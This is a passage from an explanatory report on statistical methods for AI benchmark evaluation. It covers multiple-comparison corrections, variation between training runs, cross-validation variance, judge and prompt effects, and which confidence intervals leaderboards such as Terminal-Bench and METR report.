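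The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the simulation it reduced the false-positive rate to 4%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before the correction and 3 afterwards. One of those three only just passed, and it narrowly failed when Mandujano Reyes analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model instead. Two reasonable analyses of the same answers can therefore give different rankings when the difference between two models is close to the threshold.

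The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala calculates that it multiplies the required number of items by about 2.1, which would raise Miller's 969 to roughly 2,000. The multiplier grows slowly with further comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models, or 666 pairs, with 100 paired observations per comparison. A similar correction raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and an evaluator would need about 2.9 times as many observations to bring it back to 0.28.

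An evaluator who cares about only one comparison, such as a new model against its predecessor, can avoid this by naming the pair before seeing any scores.

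## Does a higher score show a better training method?

A paired comparison of two trained models doesn't show which training method is better, because a claim about a method also covers models that nobody has trained yet. The margin of error for such a claim has to include how much results vary between training runs.

### Classifiers and learning algorithms

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier and builds it into the instrument, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter is selling a learning algorithm, which trains on the messages each user marks as junk. The company needs to know which algorithm usually produces the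 better filter.

Dietterich sorts the statistical questions of machine learning into nine types. Eight concern a single field of application, and they differ in whether they are about a classifier or an algorithm, whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose between two candidates, and whether data is plentiful or scarce. The ninth is which algorithm will do better in new fields, and Dietterich calls it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult of all.

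A statistical test for comparing algorithms has to allow for random variation from the choice of test items, the choice of training data, the algorithm itself (a neural network starts from random values) and any wrong labels. It should find a difference only if the algorithms differ in their average accuracy over all training sets of a given size and all items in the population.

McNemar's test, a standard choice for right-or-wrong scores, doesn't fully meet this requirement. The researcher trains both algorithms on one training set and counts the test items that only the first classifier gets wrong, n₀₁, and the items that only the second gets wrong, n₁₀. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

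(|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀) > 3.84.

If the classifiers disagree on 100 items, a split of 60 to 40 gives 3.61 and just misses significance, while 61 to 39 gives 4.41 and reaches it. Apart from the −1, which corrects for counting whole items, the test is the same as the earlier paired comparison of two models. Each algorithm trains only once, so the test can't measure how much the result would change with another training set or random start. Dietterich therefore advises using it to compare algorithms only if one believes this variation is small. The result also applies to the training set size the researcher used, which is smaller than the full dataset because some data had to be kept for testing.

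### What one training run leaves out

Suppose a method produces many models, and write the score of model m on item i as

s = μ + a_m + b_i + c_mi.

Here μ is the method's average accuracy, a_m is how much better or worse model m is than that average over the whole item population, and b_i is how easy item i is for the method's models in general. The rest, c_mi, contains the model's particular strengths and weaknesses, along with any answer noise. If M models each answer the same n items, the variance of the overall average is

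τ²/M + Var(b)/n + Var(c)/(Mn),

where τ² is the variance of a_m. More items don't reduce the first term, and more training runs don't reduce the second.

When two methods share their test items, pairing reduces the second term but not τ², because the two methods' training runs are separate. Suppose τ is 1 point for both methods, and a researcher trains one model with each. If the two models get different results on 10% of 1,000 items, the margin is about ±2.0 points for the difference between the models and ±3.4 for the difference between the methods. With 100,000 items, the margins would be ±0.2 for the models and ±2.8 for the methods.

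If we retrain a model a few times, the standard deviation of its scores on one test set estimates √(τ² + Var(c)/n), not τ. It can be well above zero even if all the models are equally good, because they succeed on different items. The paired interval for two models already includes Var(c)/n, so adding the whole seed variance would count that term twice. Retraining also can't reveal the variance from b_i, as Wang points out, because the items stay the same.

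### Cross-validation and its missing variance

If data are scarce but training takes little compute, a researcher can use cross-validation. In one common version, the researcher splits the dataset at random into a training part and a test part, trains a model, records its score, and repeats this with a new split. After J splits, the naive standard error is S/√J, where S is the standard deviation of the J scores.

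This interval shrinks as J grows although the dataset stays the same, much as the few-shot interval does with more tasks. The size of the error follows from two averages. If each score has variance σ² and any two scores have correlation ρ, the average of J scores has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

The spread between the scores doesn't include what they have in common, so S² is on average only (1 − ρ)σ². Dividing the first expression by the second shows that the variance of the average should be

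(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × S²,

while the naive formula has only the 1/J.

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2003 to set ρ to n_test/(n_test + n_train), the share of the data that each split uses for testing. An item in one split's test set has exactly this chance of being in another's. If a model's result on an item didn't depend on which training data it saw, the overlap between test sets would be the only source of correlation, and ρ would equal the average overlap. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is n_test/n_train, and the corrected variance is

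(1/J + n_test/n_train) × S².

With 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, the corrected standard error is 1.45 times the naive one after 10 splits and 3.5 times after 100. The table applies this to a dataset of 1,000 items and a method with 85% accuracy, assuming the approximation is exact. The last column gives the share of naive 95% intervals that would contain the method's accuracy.

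| Random splits | Naive margin | Corrected margin | Naive intervals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±3.1 points | 79% |
| 100 | ±0.7 | ±2.3 | 43% |
| 1,000 | ±0.2 | ±2.2 | 15% |

Under this approximation, the corrected margin shrinks towards 2.2 points as the number of splits grows. A single test of one classifier on all 1,000 items in the dataset would have the same margin.

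Repeated splits can improve precision by more than the approximation predicts. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured the gain as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of repeated splits. With 20% of the data used for testing, the approximation limits the gain to 5. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, but 15 for a method based on random features. On real data, it reached about 11 after 20 splits.

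A gain of 11 is equivalent to more than twice the whole dataset, which is possible because every split also trains a new model. If different models fail on different items, testing an item again provides new information, just as repeated answers do when there is answer noise. That would also explain why ridge regression gained least, since its predictions change little from one training set to another. But the measure covers only the error from having a finite test set. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own true accuracy before calculating it, which removes the variation between training runs. A gain of 11 therefore doesn't mean that the interval for the method can be √11 times narrower.

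### Why there is no exact correction

The correction needs a guess at ρ because the data can't provide an unbiased estimate of it. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves this for the version that divides the data into K parts and tests on each part once. For that version, no formula for the variance is right on average for every possible distribution of data.

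Random splits illustrate the difficulty. The average squared score estimates σ² + μ², where μ is the method's true accuracy, and the average product of two different scores estimates ρσ² + μ². The variance of the average score is σ²/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρσ², so weighting the two estimates by 1/J and (J − 1)/J gives an estimate of that variance plus μ². Removing μ² requires knowing μ. The square of the measured average can't be used in its place, because the weighted sum equals that square exactly and subtracting it leaves zero. One dataset yields only one average, so estimating how much such averages vary requires other datasets or an assumption.

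Naive intervals can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a problem with 90 examples and 1,000 measurements on each. Naive intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times wider to achieve the intended rate. The paper's nested cross-validation, which runs further rounds of cross-validation to estimate the missing covariance, came close to that rate in many cases.

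Cross-validation does at least estimate the method's average error, which is the relevant quantity for a claim about methods. Bates and colleagues prove this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the gaps between the data and the fitted line, while the fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients. Once the input measurements are fixed, the gaps and the coefficients are statistically independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular fit has a higher or lower error than average.

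Dietterich's solution removes most of the overlap. The researcher splits the data into random halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, and does this five times. Each repetition gives two differences between the algorithms, p₁ and p₂, and a variance estimate s² = (p₁ − p₂)²/2. The test divides the first of the ten differences by the square root of the average s², and the result is significant if it is beyond ±2.57. For example, a first difference of 3 points with a typical s of 1.5 gives 2.0, which is not significant. The test uses one difference instead of the average of all ten because Dietterich found that the average was sometimes far off, since the results within a cross-validation are correlated.

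This "5×2" test trains each algorithm ten times, each time on only half the data. Dietterich recommends it when that many runs are feasible, and McNemar's test when only one is. In Dietterich's simulations, a paired t-test on many random splits, then the most popular test in machine learning, found so many false differences that he says nobody should use it.

### How much do training runs differ?

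Deep learning made repeated training expensive, but results still varied from one training run to another. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues studied five deep-learning tasks and found that data sampling, random starting values and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all markedly affected results.

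In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. The scores didn't improve, so they spent weeks building five more sets of training data. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret.

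The 1,000-item benchmark has a reported sampling error of ±3.4 points. Even if the retrained models' errors were uncorrelated across items, the margin for the difference between two of them would be only 4.8 points. So the weak model probably scored lower because it was worse in general, not just because of which items were sampled. It failed to write its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

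The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. From this, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 training runs per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. They couldn't do either number of runs. These numbers are rough, because with only three runs from a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The scores may not be normally distributed either, since two good runs and one bad one look more like a method that occasionally fails. Some properties hardly varied between runs. For example, all three models reasoned in Greek.

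Differences between seeds can also come mostly from which items a model happens to get right. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry tested on 1,000 items. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate by 1.0 point, and the 95% interval, 0.1 to 2.0 points, excluded zero. With new seeds, the effect disappeared. The average error rates for different training-set sizes ranged from 3.97% to 4.07%, a difference of one test item.

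The paper correctly concludes that significance with a single seed doesn't imply that a result will replicate, but its numbers don't show that some seeds produce better models. Models that differed only in their seed disagreed on 16 to 32 predictions. If they were equally good and each disagreement favoured one or the other at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The observed standard deviations were 0.12 to 0.38 points. In the earlier formula, Var(c)/n accounts for the whole spread, so τ could be zero. The significant result may have been a false positive among several comparisons.

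*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) measured text generation with chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference text. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.62 to 0.97 points. The confidence interval for a single model was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5. Paired comparisons across items showed several significant differences between the fine-tuned models, but intervals based on seeds showed none on this measure. The data therefore support the claim that some of these fine-tuned models are better than others, but not that fine-tuning one base model would usually work better than fine-tuning another.

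Sometimes the gap between two training methods is much larger than the variation between runs. *PRISM* (2026) introduces a way to train a model that designs teams of AI agents, and compares it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Over three runs of each method, the average across benchmarks varied by at most 0.20 points, while the new method led by 3.18. Averaging over benchmarks helps keep this variation small. On a single mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation reached 1.94.

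Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text, also gives different results from run to run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Accuracy varied greatly on most benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed and only the models' starting values changed.

To separate the effects of starting values and data order, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small models with each varied alone and five with both varied. The standard deviation of the loss, which measures prediction error on text, was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. The paper's explanation, based on earlier work, is that a small disturbance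 at the start is enough to produce most of the final variation. Five runs of each kind can't settle the matter, but the result suggests that fixing the data order won't make training much more repeatable.

Changing only the seed may also underestimate how much scores vary with the training data. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation between training seeds was 0.41 and 0.56 points for two sets of models with 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.03 and 0.09 for models with 3.33 billion. Larger models' scores might vary less between seeds, but each figure comes from just three runs. When the researchers drew a different random selection of documents for one of the larger models, the standard deviation was 0.45 points, five times that from changing the training seed alone.

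### When nobody can afford to retrain

Researchers rarely retrain a large language model just to measure noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines separate measures for the noise from seeds and from data order, but says they take too much compute to estimate at large scale, and instead uses the variation between successive saved versions of a single run. Measuring this variation takes little compute, but all the saved versions share one seed and one data order, so their spread can't show how another run would have scored.

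With only one model per method, a claim about the methods requires an assumption about τ, the standard deviation of scores between training runs, perhaps based on smaller experiments. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of τ√2, so even on an unlimited test set, a lead would have to exceed about 2.8τ to be significant, or 1.4 points if τ is 0.5 points.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) follows roughly this approach. It tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial symbol sequences before it sees real text. The main experiments use one run per configuration, with two additional seeds at one configuration to estimate how much results vary between runs. The large gains on two text-completion tests appeared with all three seeds. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points,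 so a single run could have shown either a small harm or a small benefit. Applying this estimate to the other configurations assumes that their results vary about as much.

Another compromise is to repeat only the last stage of training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) ran its final stage with three seeds from one starting model and got accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%. The paper states that these figures are conditional on that starting model and don't measure how much the full training process varies. *PRISM* also started all its runs from one checkpoint, so its result shows that the new method improves on fine-tuning for that checkpoint, but other starting models remain untested.

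Kirouane and Petrocheilos got some replication without running identical configurations many times. They found one effect of the training recipe on accuracy consistently across 15 separately trained models, which differed in their data and training schedules. A lucky run is unlikely to explain an effect that persists while the seed and several other things change. However, such a collection can reveal only effects large enough to stand out from all the other differences between the models.

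### Methods on new datasets

Researchers usually want a method to work on data from other sources too, which is Dietterich's ninth question. Eve and colleagues don't cover this case because it needs different statistics, for which they cite Janez Demšar's 2006 work. The usual approach treats the difference between the two methods' scores on each dataset as a single observation, however many items the dataset has.

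The sign test only counts wins. If the methods were equally good, each dataset would be a coin flip, and the probability that one of them wins at least 8 out of 10 would be 11%. For at least 9 wins, it would be 2%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the losses. If a method wins 8 out of 10 and its two losses are the smallest differences, the rank sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which gives a p-value of 1%. If its two losses are the largest differences, the sum is 19 and the result is far from significant.

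Dietterich objects that these tests ignore the uncertainty of each individual comparison. They do give a dataset with 100 items the same weight as one with 100,000, but noise still affects the result, because it makes the differences more scattered and a consistent pattern of wins less likely. Language models raise a more serious problem. In the classical design, researchers train each method afresh on each dataset, so ten datasets involve ten training runs per method. A researcher who tests one pretrained model on ten benchmarks has only one training run, and any luck in that run affects all ten scores. The test then supports a claim about two models on new benchmarks, but it still leaves out τ.

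Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has the opposite convention. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed calculating intervals by resampling the training runs within each task, such as an Atari game, while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Such an interval covers new training runs on the same games. As an invented example, suppose a researcher trains two algorithms five times on each of 26 games. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across runs of the same game, and the average difference for each game has a standard deviation of 30 points across games. The margin of error for the overall average difference is then ±3.4 points for these 26 games and ±12 points for other games like them.

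### Four safety benchmarks

The number of benchmarks limits what even a very large study can establish. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six leading models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, passes them to several copies of the model and combines the results. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

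That interval comes from resampling the test cases, with the models and benchmarks fixed. The average effect was about −19 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and about +8 on XSTest, a test of unnecessary refusals. The 7.3 points are therefore a precise average for this mix of benchmarks, but they don't reliably predict the effect on a fifth benchmark. Much of the effect probably comes from the format, because map-reduce dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the partial questions.

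Gringras also asked whether a model's average safety score would keep its relative position if other benchmarks and scaffolds were equally acceptable. In generalizability theory, the answer is a coefficient,

G = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_e²),

where σ_p² is the variance between models in their expected scores over all acceptable conditions, and σ_e² is the variance that the particular choice of conditions adds. A value of 1 means that the choice makes no difference to the comparison, and 0 means that the measured differences between models reflect nothing else. Gringras estimated G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

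The estimate of σ_p² was 0.00069, so the models' expected scores have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. A G of 0.251 implies that the choice of conditions adds error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which makes the margin for the difference between two models' averages about 13 points. Most of this error comes from models being relatively safe on some benchmarks and relatively unsafe on others, and more questions from the same four benchmarks can't average it out. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 45 benchmarks.

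These projections depend on a very uncertain estimate. One model had no usable results on the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether models tell users what they want to hear, so the calculation uses only five models. Without that benchmark, G is 0.58. With the data from before exclusions, it is 0.00, and a method that can use all six models gives 0.37. The interval comes from resampling the five models while keeping the same four benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much G would change with other benchmarks. G also depends on how much the models differ, so adding a much less safe model would increase σ_p² and could raise G without making any score more precise.

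Gringras concludes that a single combined safety score shouldn't decide whether a company deploys a model. The data don't show that a model with a higher average on these four benchmarks would also have a higher average on four others. They also don't show that a combined score is useless, since a reliability of 0.879 would be very good.

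## Which interval should an evaluation report?

Most evaluations should report the population interval, because most readers of a benchmark score care about tasks that aren't in the benchmark. But some evaluations are about their own items, and for those a population interval can hide a real change.

### When the items are the target

Software companies keep regression suites, which test for faults they have already fixed. Suppose a company runs 300 past failures of its customer-service assistant ten times each on the old and the new version, and the score falls by 1.5 points, from 92.0% to 90.5%. If the answer-noise variance averages 0.03 for each version, and the change in success probability has a variance of 0.02 across cases, the fixed-dataset margin for the difference is 0.9 points and the population margin is 1.8. The update has therefore made the assistant worse on these cases, and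 the company should find out why. The fall would look inconclusive if the report gave only the population interval.

The same reasoning applies to Wang's examples of a published driving test and a list of open problems, and to any test that includes every possible case.

A fixed-dataset interval also needs fewer assumptions. Berk and Freedman's objection to imaginary populations doesn't apply to it, since anyone with access to the same system can rerun the same items and see whether the scores agree. The evaluator still has to assume that the system doesn't change between runs and the answers are independent.

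### When the items stand for an ability

Miller and Wang both hold that evaluators usually want to measure an underlying ability, so the interval has to include item-sampling noise. People choose models for their own code and their own customers, and a narrow interval next to a score will influence that choice whatever caveats accompany it.

Reading an interval for the existing items as a population interval also does more harm than the reverse mistake. It makes people too confident, often badly so, as in the LeetCode simulations by Zhou and colleagues, while the reverse usually makes them too cautious.

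NIST lets the evaluator choose, and asks only that they define the measure of accuracy explicitly. It calls generalised accuracy a reasonable choice when the questions represent a larger set. NIST and Wang disagree about how often evaluators care only about their own items, but not about the statistics. An evaluator with repeated answers to each question can calculate both intervals, and then has to decide which one to print beside the headline score.

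### What evaluators report now

The margins reported for Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that Wang criticised, are a clear example of an interval for reruns. The official leaderboard for version 2.1 gives margins of 2.0 to 2.9 points, from five runs of each task, but does not explain them. *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, says the margin for the newer version reflects variance between runs.

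The published numbers fit that description. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 4.0 with 64.8% ± 3.1, which corresponds to 214 successes in 330 attempts, or five attempts at each of 66 tasks. If ±3.1 is a 95% margin for reruns, the answer-noise variance is about 0.083. The total variance of one attempt is 0.648 × 0.352 = 0.228, which leaves 0.145 for differences between tasks. The population margin is then

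1.96 × √( (0.145 + 0.083/5) / 66 ) ≈ 0.097,

or 9.7 points, about three times the published margin.

GPT-6 Astra, in third place, is 6.6 points behind Opus 5.5. The fixed-dataset margin for that difference is about 4.2 points, so Opus 5.5 is better on these 66 tasks. By the same calculation, the lead is significant for new tasks only if the correlation between the two systems' success probabilities across tasks is above about 0.86. It may be that high, but we can't tell from the leaderboard's margins.

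A report that gives a fixed-dataset interval for Terminal-Bench should also state the benchmark's version. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, including two that every model in the latest generation solved in all five attempts. Putting those two back would raise Opus 5.5's score by about a point. Removing tasks that every current model solves reliably also narrows the item population to tasks that current models don't all solve reliably.

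Intervals based only on reruns are common elsewhere. Solomon Messing lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and Vals.ai among the evaluations that use them in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In its system cards, OpenAI resamples only the attempts at each problem and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena report intervals that also account for the sampling of items. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

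Readers also need to check the confidence level. Epoch AI plots one standard error on either side of the mean, which gives roughly a 68% interval, so its bars are about half as wide as 95% bars from the same data.

An index that combines several benchmarks is harder to judge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine evaluations and gives the number of items and repeats for each, which allows a rough estimate of both intervals. If a model scores 50% on every evaluation and differences between items account for 70% of the variance of a single answer, the index has a fixed-dataset margin of about 0.9 points and a population margin of about 2.7. These estimates leave out AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings from pairwise comparisons.

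About 95% of that population variance comes from four small benchmarks (FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt), which together have 308 tasks and half the weight of the index. The 4,000 questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond contribute about 2%, so adding more such questions would barely improve the index's precision. Both margins treat the choice of benchmarks and their weights as fixed, so neither covers an index built from other benchmarks.

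METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a much broader interval. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. For a task of length t, the model is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) fits this curve to about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. To get the interval, a computer redraws the families at random with replacement, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. The 95% interval runs between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of many such fits.

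For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that "we mean those error bars". If anything, redrawing task families, tasks and attempts makes the interval somewhat too wide for new task families, because the differences between family results already include the variation between tasks and attempts.

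The interval doesn't cover errors in the task lengths or the shape of the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, largely because that model did very well on five machine-learning research tasks.

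METR later enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and METR (2026) found that the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This is encouraging but not a strong test, because only 73 of the 228 tasks were new. The tasks are also mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons in other fields may be very different, and that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is already above 16 hours.

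*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals that capture sampling variability over its tasks. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in designing language lessons. Each task is run three times, and an AI judge marks the answers against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5% (84.9% to 86.2%) and GPT 5.4 scored 84.1% (83.4% to 84.8%). Edgell and colleagues say that the intervals don't cover errors by the judge, and that such errors could account for the gaps between the top models. The tasks also may not be fully independent, because the authors produced them in batches and used expert feedback on each batch to shape the next.

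| Interval | What varies | What stays fixed | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Runs | The 66 tasks and the agent set-up | Expected score on this version |
| METR's time horizon | Task families, tasks and runs | Task lengths, type of curve, fields of work | Horizon on similar software tasks |
| L2-Bench | Tasks and answers | Judge and rubric | Expected score on similar tasks, as this judge marks them |

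### A Bayesian interval for very few items

Agent evaluations sometimes have fewer than 20 tasks in a category, because a single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, addresses this problem with hierarchical Bayesian models. A hierarchical model represents answers as grouped within items, items within subject areas, and so on. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with the data.

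The gain comes from partial pooling, in which each category borrows information from the others. Suppose an agent succeeds on about 30% of tasks overall, and true success rates differ between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points. In one category it solves 3 of 5 tasks. An average of five tasks has a standard error of about 20 points, so the 60% is weak evidence. In a simple version of the calculation, the weight on the category's own result is

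0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2,

and the estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. Its standard deviation is about 9 points instead of 20.

That precision depends on the assumption that the category resembles the others. If the agent is unusually good at it, with a true rate of 60%, the estimate will be far too low. The analyst also has to know how much categories differ, but can't estimate this reliably from only a few, for the same reason that two code repositories weren't enough in Qiu's experiment. With so few categories, the result depends heavily on the prior.

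The prior also matters for safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a score alone gives no guidance when it is close to a threshold, such as 25% on a test of dangerous capabilities. A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. Suppose a model solves 6 of 20 tasks. The probability that its true rate exceeds 25% is 74% if the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, but 21% if the prior is equivalent to 20 earlier tasks with a 10% success rate. A report that gives such a probability should therefore show it under more than one prior.

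Evaluators who use a hierarchical model still have to choose an estimand. The same fitted model can give an interval for the existing items, by using their estimated difficulties, or for new items, by averaging over the difficulties they might have. The HiBayES paper says in a flowchart that there is "no need for statistics" if a system's output is deterministic. That is correct for benchmark accuracy but wrong for generalised accuracy, for which the deterministic image classifier still has an interval of ±2.2 points.

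The paper also treats complete overlap between two systems' intervals as support for equivalence. With fewer than 20 items this is risky, because wide intervals can overlap completely even when the systems differ by a lot. It would be safer to calculate the interval for the difference and check that it contains only differences too small to matter.

### Prompts, harnesses and judges

If an evaluator uses only one prompt and one AI judge, neither a fixed-dataset interval nor an ordinary population interval accounts for how the result would vary with other prompts and judges. Messing tested this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, each scored by three judges with five prompts. The target was the average result over all 15 combinations. Nominal 95% intervals from a single combination did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. A standard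 deviation of about 1.4 points between combinations would be enough to explain both results, because it is small compared with the sampling error of about 5 points for 100 pairs but larger than the 1.1 points for 2,000.

These choices matter much more on some benchmarks than on others. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. On MMLU, which needs no judge, the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. That figure leaves out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including this prompt and counting those answers as wrong would raise the prompts' share to 70%. As with items, the evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts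 are acceptable substitutes before the variance between prompts has a clear meaning.

An agent's score depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step, just as other scores depend on the prompt. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's. When both use the Terminus 2 harness, Fable leads 80.4% to 78.2%. For version 2.0, Messing estimated that the effect of a harness differs between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If a comparison of two models in one harness is meant to apply to harnesses in general, its margin of error is then at least 1.96 × 3.5 × √2, or 9.7 points, however many tasks the benchmark has. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while Messing's wider intervals overlapped for all 16. Some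 of these differences may still be real, because overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derived a limit on what more items can achieve when one judge does all the marking. A judge who is equally strict with everyone does no harm to a comparison. The trouble comes from judges who favour different systems. Let σ_s² be the variance between systems' true average scores and σ_sj² the variance from such preferences. With unlimited items and one judge, the reliability of the scores, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as Gringras's coefficient, approaches

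σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²).

This ceiling doesn't depend on the number of items. Anand estimated it from about 350,000 judgments on a scale of 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges, three of them included only to test the effect of unusual choices, and 0.798 with the six current-generation judges. The interval for the second figure, 0.68 to 0.87, includes 0.8, the value researchers often ask for by convention. The other three sets of questions had ceilings of 0.83 to 0.93 with the current judges. So one judge is often good enough, but evaluators can't know this without trying several.

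Changing the task can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the ceiling rose to 0.986. The experiment covered only 11 systems, but the lower end of the interval was still 0.934. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can remove most of this effect by showing every pair in both orders.

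Anand also collected 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference detectable with one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because the 0.54 comes from comparing very different systems. Many papers compare two versions of one model, and a judge's stylistic preferences will probably affect both versions' scores similarly. The 0.54 threshold also applies to claims about judges in general, so a paper can still establish the narrower claim that its method scores higher according to one named judge.

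Replacing AI graders can change scores even on a broad index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its graders in August, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points, which is as large as the rough population margin calculated above.

### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft gives voluntary advice to developers, deployers and outside evaluators of language models and agents, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

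*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, wrote it for third-party evaluators. The document recommends repeating trials for each item, calculating how many items are needed, and checking AI judges against human judgements. It also advises reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian kind), but gives no advice on whether these should cover new items.

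The two documents differ most in scope. The Network excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of agents, where expensive tasks make item-sampling noise especially large. The Network's example of something to measure, a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, requires a population interval. An evaluator who followed the advice to repeat trials and reported only the spread between them would have an interval for the wrong quantity.

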